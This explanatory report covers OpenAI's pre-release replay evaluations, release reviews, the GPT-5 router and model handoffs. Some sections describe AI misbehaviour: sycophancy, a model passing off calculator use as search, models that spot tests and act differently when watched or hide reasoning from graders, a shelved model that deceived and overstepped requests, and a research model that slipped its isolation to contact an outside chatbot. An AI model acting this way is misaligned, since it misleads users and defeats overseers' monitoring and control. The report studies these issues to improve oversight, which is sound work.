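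None of these calculations would have prevented the April release's failure. The model was sycophantic often enough for ordinary users to notice within a weekend, and a larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

### How well replay predicted later releases

OpenAI described evaluations built from production conversations in a December 2025 blog post. Williams and colleagues later tested the approach on GPT-5 Thinking models released between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. Each sampled conversation ended with a user's message, to which the candidate model wrote one reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as invented facts or deceptive claims about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real replies in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour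 with their forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared replay with difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

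For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its estimates were closer in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in eight. A release gate is meant to catch these larger changes, but reviewers don't know in advance which categories will have them.

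The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and engineers can reduce these differences. Replay would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

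Sycophancy was not one of the 20 categories. The closest was encouraging harmful emotional reliance. The forecast for GPT-5.4 in that category was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's actual rate of 12.6, but the rate after release was 32.1. Reliance may develop over several replies, and the replay produced only one, but longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. Replay would therefore be an uncertain safeguard against another update like the one in April 2025, even with a grader for the relevant behaviour.

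Agents are harder to replay because each step can depend on files, websites and earlier commands. Giving an untested model real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, its programming assistant. A third model then tried to tell the simulated records from the real ones. When the simulating model had the extra information, the third model mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without it. This was little better than guessing.

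Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explore using WildChat instead, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper, forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons. That is better than guessing, but too weak for a regulator or customer to approve a release on that evidence alone.

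### When a model recognises a test

Every check before release relies on the model behaving the same way afterwards. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules only because it expects to be watched. It would then pass the check and behave differently with users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues its developers' and users' intentions.

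Ordinary test questions are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labelled 99 to 100 per cent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the evaluations by obvious cues such as exam-style questions. In alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62 to 76 per cent of samples, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.08 per cent of replayed ones.

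Replay therefore removes most of the cues that let GPT-5.2 recognise tests. A more capable model might still find some, especially with simulated tools, where one implausible file or response could reveal the test. Replay would also miss misbehaviour that depends on a rare request absent from the sample. Graders detect some kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to hide its intentions there could pass even if it never recognised the test. There is no sign, however, that GPT-4o behaved differently under test in April 2025, and users in the trial saw the sycophantic version and liked it.

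### Release reviews since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI already had a formal release check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but no comparable process for personality. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

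By September 2026, behaviour alone could stop a release, whereas in early 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. By contrast, when an earlier Astra model became the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards rather than cancellation.

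OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily it can be monitored, partly by replaying records of Codex work. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results and reviews warnings from staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

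Staff use resembles a canary release in that a small group tries the model first. But keeping the group small does less to limit the harm, because a model used by staff may have access to OpenAI's source code, internal messages and infrastructure. A chatbot that flatters 1 per cent of users does roughly 1 per cent of the harm of a full release, whereas an agent with this access could do serious damage in a single run. OpenAI therefore monitors all use of its frontier models at this stage.

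Detecting a problem quickly does not ensure that a model is stopped quickly. On September 20, 2026, a research model used a gap in its isolation to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a research model is simpler than the 24-hour rollback of GPT-4o, in which OpenAI had to replace the model for hundreds of millions of users.

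OpenAI is also working towards *safety cases*, structured arguments that use evidence to show that a risk is acceptable. They require the developer to explain why its tests would have caught a fault, which good scores alone do not show. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

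Some faults take time to appear, however good the tests are. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum testing period before a developer can use a much more capable model, even internally. The minimum would be ten days at first and might rise to 90. The period would begin when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, so that nobody could substitute a different version at the end unnoticed. Developers could use a model early in an emergency, for example if they needed a corrected model to counter one that was already causing damage.

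## GPT-5 and the router that chose a model for each prompt

On August 7, 2025, less than four months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o again. This time it also withdrew most of the other models in ChatGPT and put a router in front of their successors. The router chose a model for each message, a choice many users had previously made from a menu. All the models behind the router shared the name GPT-5.

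### Several models under one name

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model that works through harder ones before it replies, and a router that picks between them in real time. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. For example, it can send a prompt containing "think hard about this" to the reasoning model. When a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model takes over.

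OpenAI trained the router continuously on data from live use: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were measurably correct. If a user gets a quick answer and then asks the reasoning model the same question, that suggests the router chose the wrong model. But the first two signals depend on what users like. Similar signals had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, so a router trained on them might favour the more pleasant model over the more accurate one.

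The two main models differed in accuracy and safety. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the fast model (gpt-5-main) answered 46 per cent correctly without web access and the reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) 55 per cent. When testers used known tricks to request help with non-violent crimes, the fast model gave an unsafe reply 6.6 per cent of the time and the reasoning model 0.5 per cent. The system card reports results for each model separately, but the risk in the live product depends on the share of prompts the router sends to each. If the router sent a fifth of these crime-related prompts to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast model, 5.4 per cent of replies to them would be unsafe.

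### Launch day

The router failed on the first day. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Altman did not say which model had answered prompts during the outage, but the complaints would make sense if hard prompts had gone to the fast model. OpenAI was also adjusting the *decision boundary*, which determines which model each prompt goes to, and Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

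The broken router was probably only one reason for the disappointment. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out that years of grand promises had raised expectations, and that GPT-5 was best at coding, which is less likely to go viral than the pictures from OpenAI's recent image generator. Someone who got a poor answer that day could not tell whether the router was broken, the router had misjudged the prompt, or the right model had made a mistake.

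### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice period before removing older models. Willison (2025) noted that these models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and those with the reasoning model o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking, so users who continued any old conversation did so with a different model.

Many users objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within a day. On August 8 Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could select it again, and could also choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes GPT-4o's return to the backlash over GPT-5's colder manner.

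Some of that coldness may have been deliberate. After the April incident, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and this time it measured sycophancy before release. The fast model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. These tests could not show how much people would miss the old manner. On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and it found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

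Two studies examined the protesters' posts under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a 2026 analysis of 1,482 posts, found signs of emotional attachment in 27 per cent and of practical dependence, such as a working routine built around the model, in 13 per cent. Since 6 per cent showed both, about two thirds showed neither. Many protesters objected to losing the choice of model. Paying customers in particular felt entitled to select their own tools, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Of these, 15 per cent were about experiences with GPT-4o and another 15 per cent were about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness. Both studies describe people who joined a protest, so the percentages do not measure how ordinary users felt.

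Researchers disagree about whether the protesters had lost anything besides a familiar companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that the newer models were less empathetic and treats the protest largely as grief over a broken attachment. That explanation fits some posts better than others, since a person who had spent months adjusting prompts to GPT-4o for a business lost that work overnight, regardless of how empathetic the new model was.

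### Routing people in distress

In September 2025, OpenAI began to use routing for safety as well. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

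Users who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that routed each message separately and switched models only temporarily (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A conversation could therefore move from GPT-4o to another model for one reply and return for the next, whereas the Anthropic fallback described earlier keeps the conversation on the new model.

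An example with invented numbers shows why such a system can annoy so many people. If one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the others, then about eleven of every twelve diverted messages come from people who are not in acute distress. A developer might accept that most people who encounter the safeguard gain nothing from it, since an unwanted change of tone does far less harm than a bad reply to someone in danger.

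On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and reported that it now handled sensitive conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. So when users sent sensitive messages to Auto or a non-reasoning model, OpenAI would route them to GPT-5 Instant instead of the slower GPT-5 Thinking.

### From automatic routing to a slider

Automatic routing for ordinary questions lasted about four months for most users. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed it for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice".

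The change probably reduced the use of reasoning models. Their use had risen after the launch from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The article argues that people wrongly assume faster answers are better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise instead of withdrawing the router.

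OpenAI next retired GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI argued that newer models had the qualities people liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because free users could not select it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second user backlash before the deadline, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. By June 2026 it had adopted a general rule that a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor appears.

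In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers into a configuration menu as an optional setting. In August, it largely removed the need for a second model on these plans. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), one model now gave both instant and more considered answers, and a slider set how much it thought. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, without a change in tone. It had announced a plan to merge the models a year earlier, in the GPT-5 system card. On September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching to Thinking for Plus and Pro but kept switching for safety.

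In late 2026, most people who use ChatGPT choose the amount of thinking themselves. Free and Go users press a "Think" button, which gives the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, more time, so pressing it does not switch models. Automatic selection remains in a few places. A setting for business customers lets the Instant option use additional thinking when a question seems to need it, and OpenAI may continue a conversation on another model when a user reaches a thinking limit. Automatic selection has also returned for "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which work between conversations, when no user is present to choose. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that dots will pick a model for each task and can use several on one job.

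### How a router decides

For a prompt x, a router picks the model m with the highest value of

q(x, m) − λ · c(x, m),

where q is the predicted quality of the model's answer, c is its expected cost, and λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. With two models, the router chooses the large one only if its predicted advantage in quality is greater than λ times its extra cost.

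Suppose the small model costs 1, the large one costs 10, and λ is 0.02. The router then chooses the large model only if its predicted chance of a good answer is at least 0.18 higher. For "Where is my parcel?", the predicted chances are 0.97 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one, so the small model answers. For a dispute over a broken delivery, they are 0.55 and 0.85, a gain of 0.30, so the large model answers. If the operator raises λ to 0.04, the required gain becomes 0.36 and the dispute goes to the small model too. Two prompts that differ by a single word may fall on opposite sides of the boundary and go to different models.

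It is hard to estimate q before any model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher survey several approaches, the simplest of which estimate a prompt's difficulty from features such as its length and rare words, or with a small classifier trained on past results. But difficulty alone can be misleading, because using the large model wastes money if a question is so hard that both models will fail. RouteLMT, a router for machine translation, therefore predicts how much the large model would improve on the small one.

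Other routers learn from human preferences. RouteLLM uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, to predict how likely the stronger model is to win on a given prompt. Adding comparisons judged by a language model substantially improved the router. Preference votes are plentiful but can be biased, so a related method, Meta-Router, is designed to correct them using a smaller set of more reliable labels.

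*Clustering* puts similar past prompts into groups and records which model did best in each. A new question about tax then goes to the model with the best record on tax questions. This fails when prompts have similar wording but differ in difficulty, such as a question about a routine tax return and one about a return involving three countries.

A *bandit* algorithm, named after slot machines, keeps learning while the system is live. It usually sends a prompt to the model it rates highest but sometimes tries another, because it receives only the chosen model's answer. Without these trials, a router that wrongly rates the small model as bad at chemistry will never send it a chemistry question, so the error will never be corrected. The drawback is that some users receive an answer from a model the router rates lower.

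*Uncertainty* methods use a model's own confidence, often measured after it has drafted an answer. But models can be confident and wrong, as Sheng and Lu found when they used confidence to predict regressions.

Once a router can rank prompts by expected gain, the operator sets the threshold from a budget. If the mean cost may not exceed 4 in the example above, a third of prompts can go to the large model, since ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4. To find the threshold, the operator runs the router on a sample of past prompts and picks the value that separates the top third from the rest. If live prompts later become harder, more than a third will cross the threshold and the cost will rise. Replacing one of the models also makes the router's estimates out of date. Some routers then need retraining, while ICL-Router instead runs the new model on a representative set of questions and adds the results to its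 records.

### Cascades and the acceptance test

A cascade avoids predicting quality from the prompt alone, because it can test the small model's actual answer. Suppose again that the small model costs 1 and the large one 10, and that the test accepts 70 per cent of the small model's answers. Every request pays for the small model and 30 per cent also pay for the large one, so the mean cost is

1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4,

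compared with 10 for sending everything to the large model. If 95 per cent of the accepted answers are correct and the large model gets 80 per cent of the escalated ones right, the overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905, or 90.5 per cent.

These figures depend on the acceptance test. To see the effect of its errors, suppose the small model is right on 70 of every 100 questions. In the case above, the test accepts 66.5 of the 70 right answers and 3.5 of the 30 wrong ones. Suppose also that the large model is right on 98 per cent of the questions the small model gets right and about 78 per cent of those it gets wrong, which fits the 80 per cent above.

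| Arrangement | Answers accepted | Mean cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test works as planned | 70% | 4.00 | 90.5% |
| Test accepts half of the wrong answers | 81.5% | 2.85 | 81.6% |
| Test rejects half of the right answers | 38.5% | 7.15 | 89.9% |
| Test accepts 70% at random | 70% | 4.00 | 76.6% |
| Large model answers everything | – | 10.00 | 91.9% |

A test that is too strict mainly wastes money, while one that is too lenient makes the system cheaper but lowers accuracy by almost nine points. An operator who watches only costs could mistake that failure for an improvement. The random test costs exactly as much as the good one but loses 14 points of accuracy, so the operator can't tell from the bill or the share of escalated requests whether the test works, and has to check a sample of the accepted answers.

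A cascade also makes the user wait for both models whenever it escalates. In this example, the cascade would cost more than the large model alone if the test rejected over 90 per cent of the small model's answers.

### Switching when the system is busy

Routers can also react to how many people are using the system. Zhang, Elnikety and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers and other neural networks in *Model-Switching* (2020). They argued that users care about *effective accuracy*, the share of requests that get a correct answer before a deadline. When demand surges, a smaller, less accurate model can serve users better than a large one with a long queue.

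Suppose that a server can answer 100 requests a second with a large model that is 90 per cent accurate, or 400 with a small one that is 80 per cent accurate. At 200 requests a second, the large model answers only half in time, so its effective accuracy is 45 per cent, against 80 per cent for the small one. If the server instead sends a third of the requests to the large model and the rest to the small one, it can answer them all in time with 83.3 per cent accuracy.

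This kind of switch is hard for users to understand because other people's requests cause it. The same question may get a better answer at midnight than at noon. If demand hovers around the threshold, the system may alternate rapidly between models. Engineers can prevent this by switching back only when demand has fallen well below the level that triggered the change. ChatGPT's usage limits ration computing power more predictably, since each person's own use triggers the switch.

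### What router benchmarks measure

*RouterArena* (2025) ranks routers on six scores, including accuracy, cost and speed. Microsoft's Azure router came first overall, but it ranked between second and ninth on the individual scores, and no router led on all of them. GPT-5 came seventh, which the paper attributes to its restricted pool of models. That position is uncertain because GPT-5 was ranked on only one of the six scores. The commercial router NotDiamond came twelfth because it often chose expensive models. On a separate test with long documents, GPT-5 was the most accurate, but the Azure router was competitive at a much lower cost.

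*LLMRouterBench* (2026) shows why a router's savings should be compared with a baseline. Running all its tests cost 229.89 with Gemini-Pro, 125.60 with GPT-5 and 5.00 with DeepSeek-V3. A router that picked models at random cost 52.17, or 77 per cent less than Gemini-Pro. An advertised saving of three quarters over the most expensive model therefore shows very little unless the company also reports accuracy.

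The same results show that a model's listed prices are a poor guide to c, the expected cost of an answer. Gemini-Pro cost about 5.5 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 on a test of tool use, but 143 times as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A router therefore has to predict the cost of each answer as well as its quality.

Both benchmarks use models from 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence of the best choice in late 2026. The benchmarks also mostly test separate questions, whereas a real router often has to choose again at each turn of a conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) is a platform for building and evaluating routers over several turns.

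### For and against routing

The main argument for routing is that most requests don't need the best model. Sending them to a cheaper one saves money that can pay for better answers to hard questions or for free access. Models also have different strengths, and Moslem and Kelleher conclude that a well-designed router can outperform the strongest single model in its pool. Routing also helps people who never open the model menu. Reasoning use among free users rose after GPT-5's launch, which suggests that many of them had not been selecting a reasoning model for the kinds of questions that OpenAI's router sends to one.

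The Decoder reported in August 2025 that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to send costly requests to cheaper models. The sharp rise in reasoning use suggests that cutting costs was not the only aim. But the suspicion is reasonable, because subscribers pay a fixed price and the provider keeps whatever it saves by choosing a cheaper model. Only the provider knows λ, and it could raise λ during a busy week without changing anything users can see. Outsiders may not even know that a router exists. One researcher told Fortune (2025) that GPT-4 might have used one too.

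Routers may also misjudge tasks with no checkable answer. A developer can run two models on a mathematics problem, see which is right and train the router on the result, but can't do this for a letter of condolence or advice about leaving a marriage. Nine of the ten tests in *LLMRouterBench*'s cost comparison have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so a router could do well on them and still choose badly for much of what people ask a chatbot. "Should I tell my brother?" is short and contains no technical terms, so a difficulty classifier might send it to the weakest model. The user would probably not notice, having never seen the stronger model's answer, and the mistake would not show up in the router's training data.

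Preference data covers personal questions, but it brings back the problem of April 2025, when users preferred flattering replies. Expert reviewers could compare both models' answers to a random sample of these questions. This would be slow and expensive, and the experts might disagree, but it would at least show whether the router classifies short emotional messages as easy.

Routing also adds a component that can fail, as it did on GPT-5's first day. Attackers can craft inputs that make a router choose the wrong model. Switching models during a conversation loses the stored results that make long chats cheaper, which reduces the savings from routing.

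A single model with adjustable effort, as in ChatGPT since August 2026, avoids the sudden changes in tone and knowledge that come with switching to a different set of weights. The user or the model still has to decide how much effort a question needs. Users may underestimate it, and models can misjudge it too. Moslem and Kelleher cite research showing that language models often think too long about simple questions and too briefly about complex ones.

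## Handing a conversation or a coding task to another model midway

A router that chooses a model for every message can cause a handoff, in which a new model continues from another model's replies. Two 2026 experiments measured how handoffs affect the quality of the result, one in short conversations and the other in long programming tasks.

### Changing the model for the last reply

Khraishi and colleagues had one model write the early replies in a conversation and another write the last. They tried nine models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, in every combination. That makes 72 pairs of different models, counting a switch from A to B separately from one from B to A.

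Each pair worked through 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the models answer ten questions about a passage, and a question such as "Where did she go next?" can depend on earlier answers. The researchers scored only the tenth answer, using F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well its words match a reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three turns, such as a required keyword or a maximum length. A conversation counts as a success only if the models follow all the instructions.

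The baseline for each pair is the second model working alone. If s(A→B, e) is the score on episode e when A writes the early replies and B the last, the effect of the switch is

δ(e) = s(A→B, e) − s(B→B, e),

averaged over all episodes. A negative average means that B does worse after A's replies than after its own. Using the same episodes on both sides prevents differences in their difficulty from distorting the result.

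On Multi-IF, the effect of switching ranged from −7.6 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, to +13.1, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CoQA it ranged from −4.5 to +4.2 points. For comparison, using GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5 nano for the whole conversation gained 10.1 points on Multi-IF and 6.8 on CoQA. The effect was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for 18 of the 72 pairs on Multi-IF, of which 16 were gains, and for 16 pairs on CoQA, of which nine were gains.

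### How much of this is a handoff effect

If switching never mattered, about four of the 72 pairs would still be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, so most of the significant results are probably real. But the tests are not independent, because all eight comparisons for a given second model share one baseline. If GPT-5 nano happened to do unusually badly when it worked alone, all eight switches to it would look like gains. On Multi-IF, 13 of the 16 significant gains are from switches to GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repeated baseline runs would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

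A more serious problem is that the Multi-IF score also reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions, as Khraishi and colleagues note. A first model that follows them well therefore raises the score even if the second model behaves exactly as it would have alone. GPT-5 nano succeeded in 33.3 per cent of episodes alone and 46.5 per cent after taking over from Sonnet 4.5, which also scored 46.5 per cent alone. Sonnet's better early replies could explain much of that gain.

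CoQA measures the handoff more cleanly because only the second model's answer counts. The passage stays in the prompt, so the second model could check the earlier answers against it, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes treats them as settled. For example, if the first model took "she" to mean the wrong sister, the second may do the same. The CoQA effects are small, however, and most pairs of models showed no detectable effect.

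### Prefix influence and suffix susceptibility

Testing every pair soon becomes expensive, since 20 models make 380 pairs. Khraishi and colleagues found that two numbers per model predict most of the effects. They fitted the equation

average effect of A→B = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε,

where μ is the average over all pairs. The *prefix influence* α(A) is how much A's early replies help or harm whichever model follows. The *suffix susceptibility* β(B) is how much B's performance changes when it follows any other model. Despite its name, a positive susceptibility means that B does better after other models than after itself. The remainder, ε, is peculiar to the pair.

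The researchers then left out each pair in turn and predicted its result from the other pairs. The equation explained 70 per cent of the variation on CoQA and 74 per cent on Multi-IF. The shared baselines may inflate these figures, because one unlucky baseline run shifts all eight results for that model in the same direction, and this shift can look like a stable trait of the model. Some predictions had the wrong sign. For a switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5 nano on CoQA, the equation predicted a gain of one point, but the researchers measured a loss of one point.

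Prefix influence was fairly similar on the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but suffix susceptibility was much less so (about 0.2). A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that copes well with another model's answers about a story will also cope with that model's formatting.

### Handing over a half-finished program

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair software, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automatic tests to check whether a repair works. It paired a cheap model with a strong one from each of two families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. *Escalation* moves a task from the cheap model to the strong one, perhaps because the cheap one seems stuck. *Downshift* moves it from the strong model to the cheap one, perhaps because the hard part seems finished.

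In every handoff, the second model received the original task, the files as the first model had left them, and one of four things: the full record of the first model's work, a summary by the first model, a summary by the second model, or only a note that another agent had worked on the task. The switch came at one of seven points, set by how many steps the first model usually needs for tasks of that difficulty. On medium tasks, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Luna after 8 to 11. Seven switch points, four ways of passing on the work and two directions make 56 arrangements per family. Adding each of the two models working alone brings this to 58 per family, or 58,000 runs over both families.

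Ganz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the user discarded the cheap model's edits at the switch and had the strong model restart the task. In this control, the user still pays for the cheap model's work up to the switch. In a second control, the user pays for a complete run by the cheap model before the strong model starts.

Two measures place each arrangement between the two models working alone. If R is the share of tasks solved and C the mean cost, then

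quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_cheap) ÷ (R_strong − R_cheap),

savings retention = 100 × (C_strong − C) ÷ (C_strong − C_cheap).

An arrangement with a quality recovery of 100 solves as many tasks as the strong model. One with a savings retention of 100 costs as little as the cheap model, and a negative savings retention means it costs more than the strong model alone.

### Moving to a stronger model

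The table gives averages over the seven switch points, counting only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

| Escalation | Claude: solved | Cost | Quality recovery | GPT: solved | Cost | Quality recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 0 | 58.7% | $0.06 | 0 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 100 | 83.7% | $0.47 | 100 |
| Full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 47 | 67.5% | $0.36 | 36 |
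| Summary by first model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 60 | 68.8% | $0.27 | 40 |
| Summary by second model | 69.6% | $0.98 | 49 | 68.8% | $0.43 | 40 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 64 | 79.7% | $0.50 | 84 |
| Restart at the switch | 79.2% | $0.90 | 100 | 83.7% | $0.51 | 100 |

When given the full record, the strong model closed less than half of the quality gap. With Claude, this handover cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start, a savings retention of −285 per cent. Even a complete Haiku run followed by a complete Opus run would have cost less, at $1.12. With GPT, handing over the full record cost less than using Sol alone, because Luna is so cheap.

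In both families, keeping only the edited files worked better than also passing on the full record. It raised the share of tasks solved by 12.2 percentage points for GPT (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 15.4) but by only 3.1 points for Claude (1.3 to 5.0), where Haiku's summary did about as well. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised the share solved only from 69.3 to 70.5 per cent, and slightly raised the cost.

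Restarting looks better still. For GPT, it costs one cent more than keeping Luna's edits and solves four percentage points more of the tasks, so those edits were a slight hindrance on average. The cheapest way to continue is from a summary by the first model. Compared with that, each extra task solved by restarting costs about $2.00 for Claude (15 cents for 7.4 points) and $1.60 for GPT. Restarting is better value than any way of continuing if a working repair is worth more than about $2.

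These figures exclude tasks that the cheap model finished before the switch, and those tasks are where starting with the cheap model saves money. The switch points were fixed in advance, whereas a programmer would switch after seeing signs of trouble. Later switches recovered less quality. With the full record, quality recovery for Claude fell from 57 per cent at the three earliest switch points to 39 per cent at the four latest.

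Hard tasks may be an exception for Claude. On those tasks, every option except the full record cost less than Opus alone and closed 65 to 74 per cent of the gap. Ganz and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because it comes from about 24 tasks at each switch point.

### Why the full record costs so much

Haiku had taken about 47 steps on average when Opus took over. Opus then needed about 27 more, only four fewer than the 31 it usually needs when it starts fresh. Excluding Haiku's share of the cost, each Opus step cost roughly 5 cents, compared with 2 cents when Opus works alone.

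This is probably because every request contains the whole history, so Opus had to process Haiku's long record again at each step. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the full record as with Haiku's summary, while the number of steps hardly changed. For GPT the factor was 1.6, perhaps because Luna had taken only about ten steps and left a shorter record.

Opus also had to process the record once without Haiku's prompt cache. Ganz and colleagues include cache charges in their costs but don't measure this one-off expense separately.

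### Moving to a weaker model

The full record becomes valuable in a downshift. The figures for each model alone differ from those above because a different set of tasks was unfinished at the switch.

| Downshift | Claude: solved | Cost | Quality recovery | GPT: solved | Cost | Quality recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 0 | 63.6% | $0.05 | 0 |
| Strong model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 100 | 85.8% | $0.47 | 100 |
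| Full record | 65.6% | $0.51 | 50 | 81.0% | $0.41 | 79 |
| Summary by first model | 66.8% | $0.52 | 56 | 79.8% | $0.43 | 72 |
| Summary by second model | 63.7% | $0.53 | 42 | 80.4% | $0.42 | 75 |
| Edited files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 28 | 75.4% | $0.43 | 53 |

When a strong model handed over to a cheap one, dropping the record gave the worst quality in both the Claude and GPT families. It was also the most expensive option for Claude. After the switch, the cheap model took 1.6 times as many steps without the record as with a summary in the Claude family, and twice as many in the GPT family, presumably because it had to rediscover information the strong model had already found.

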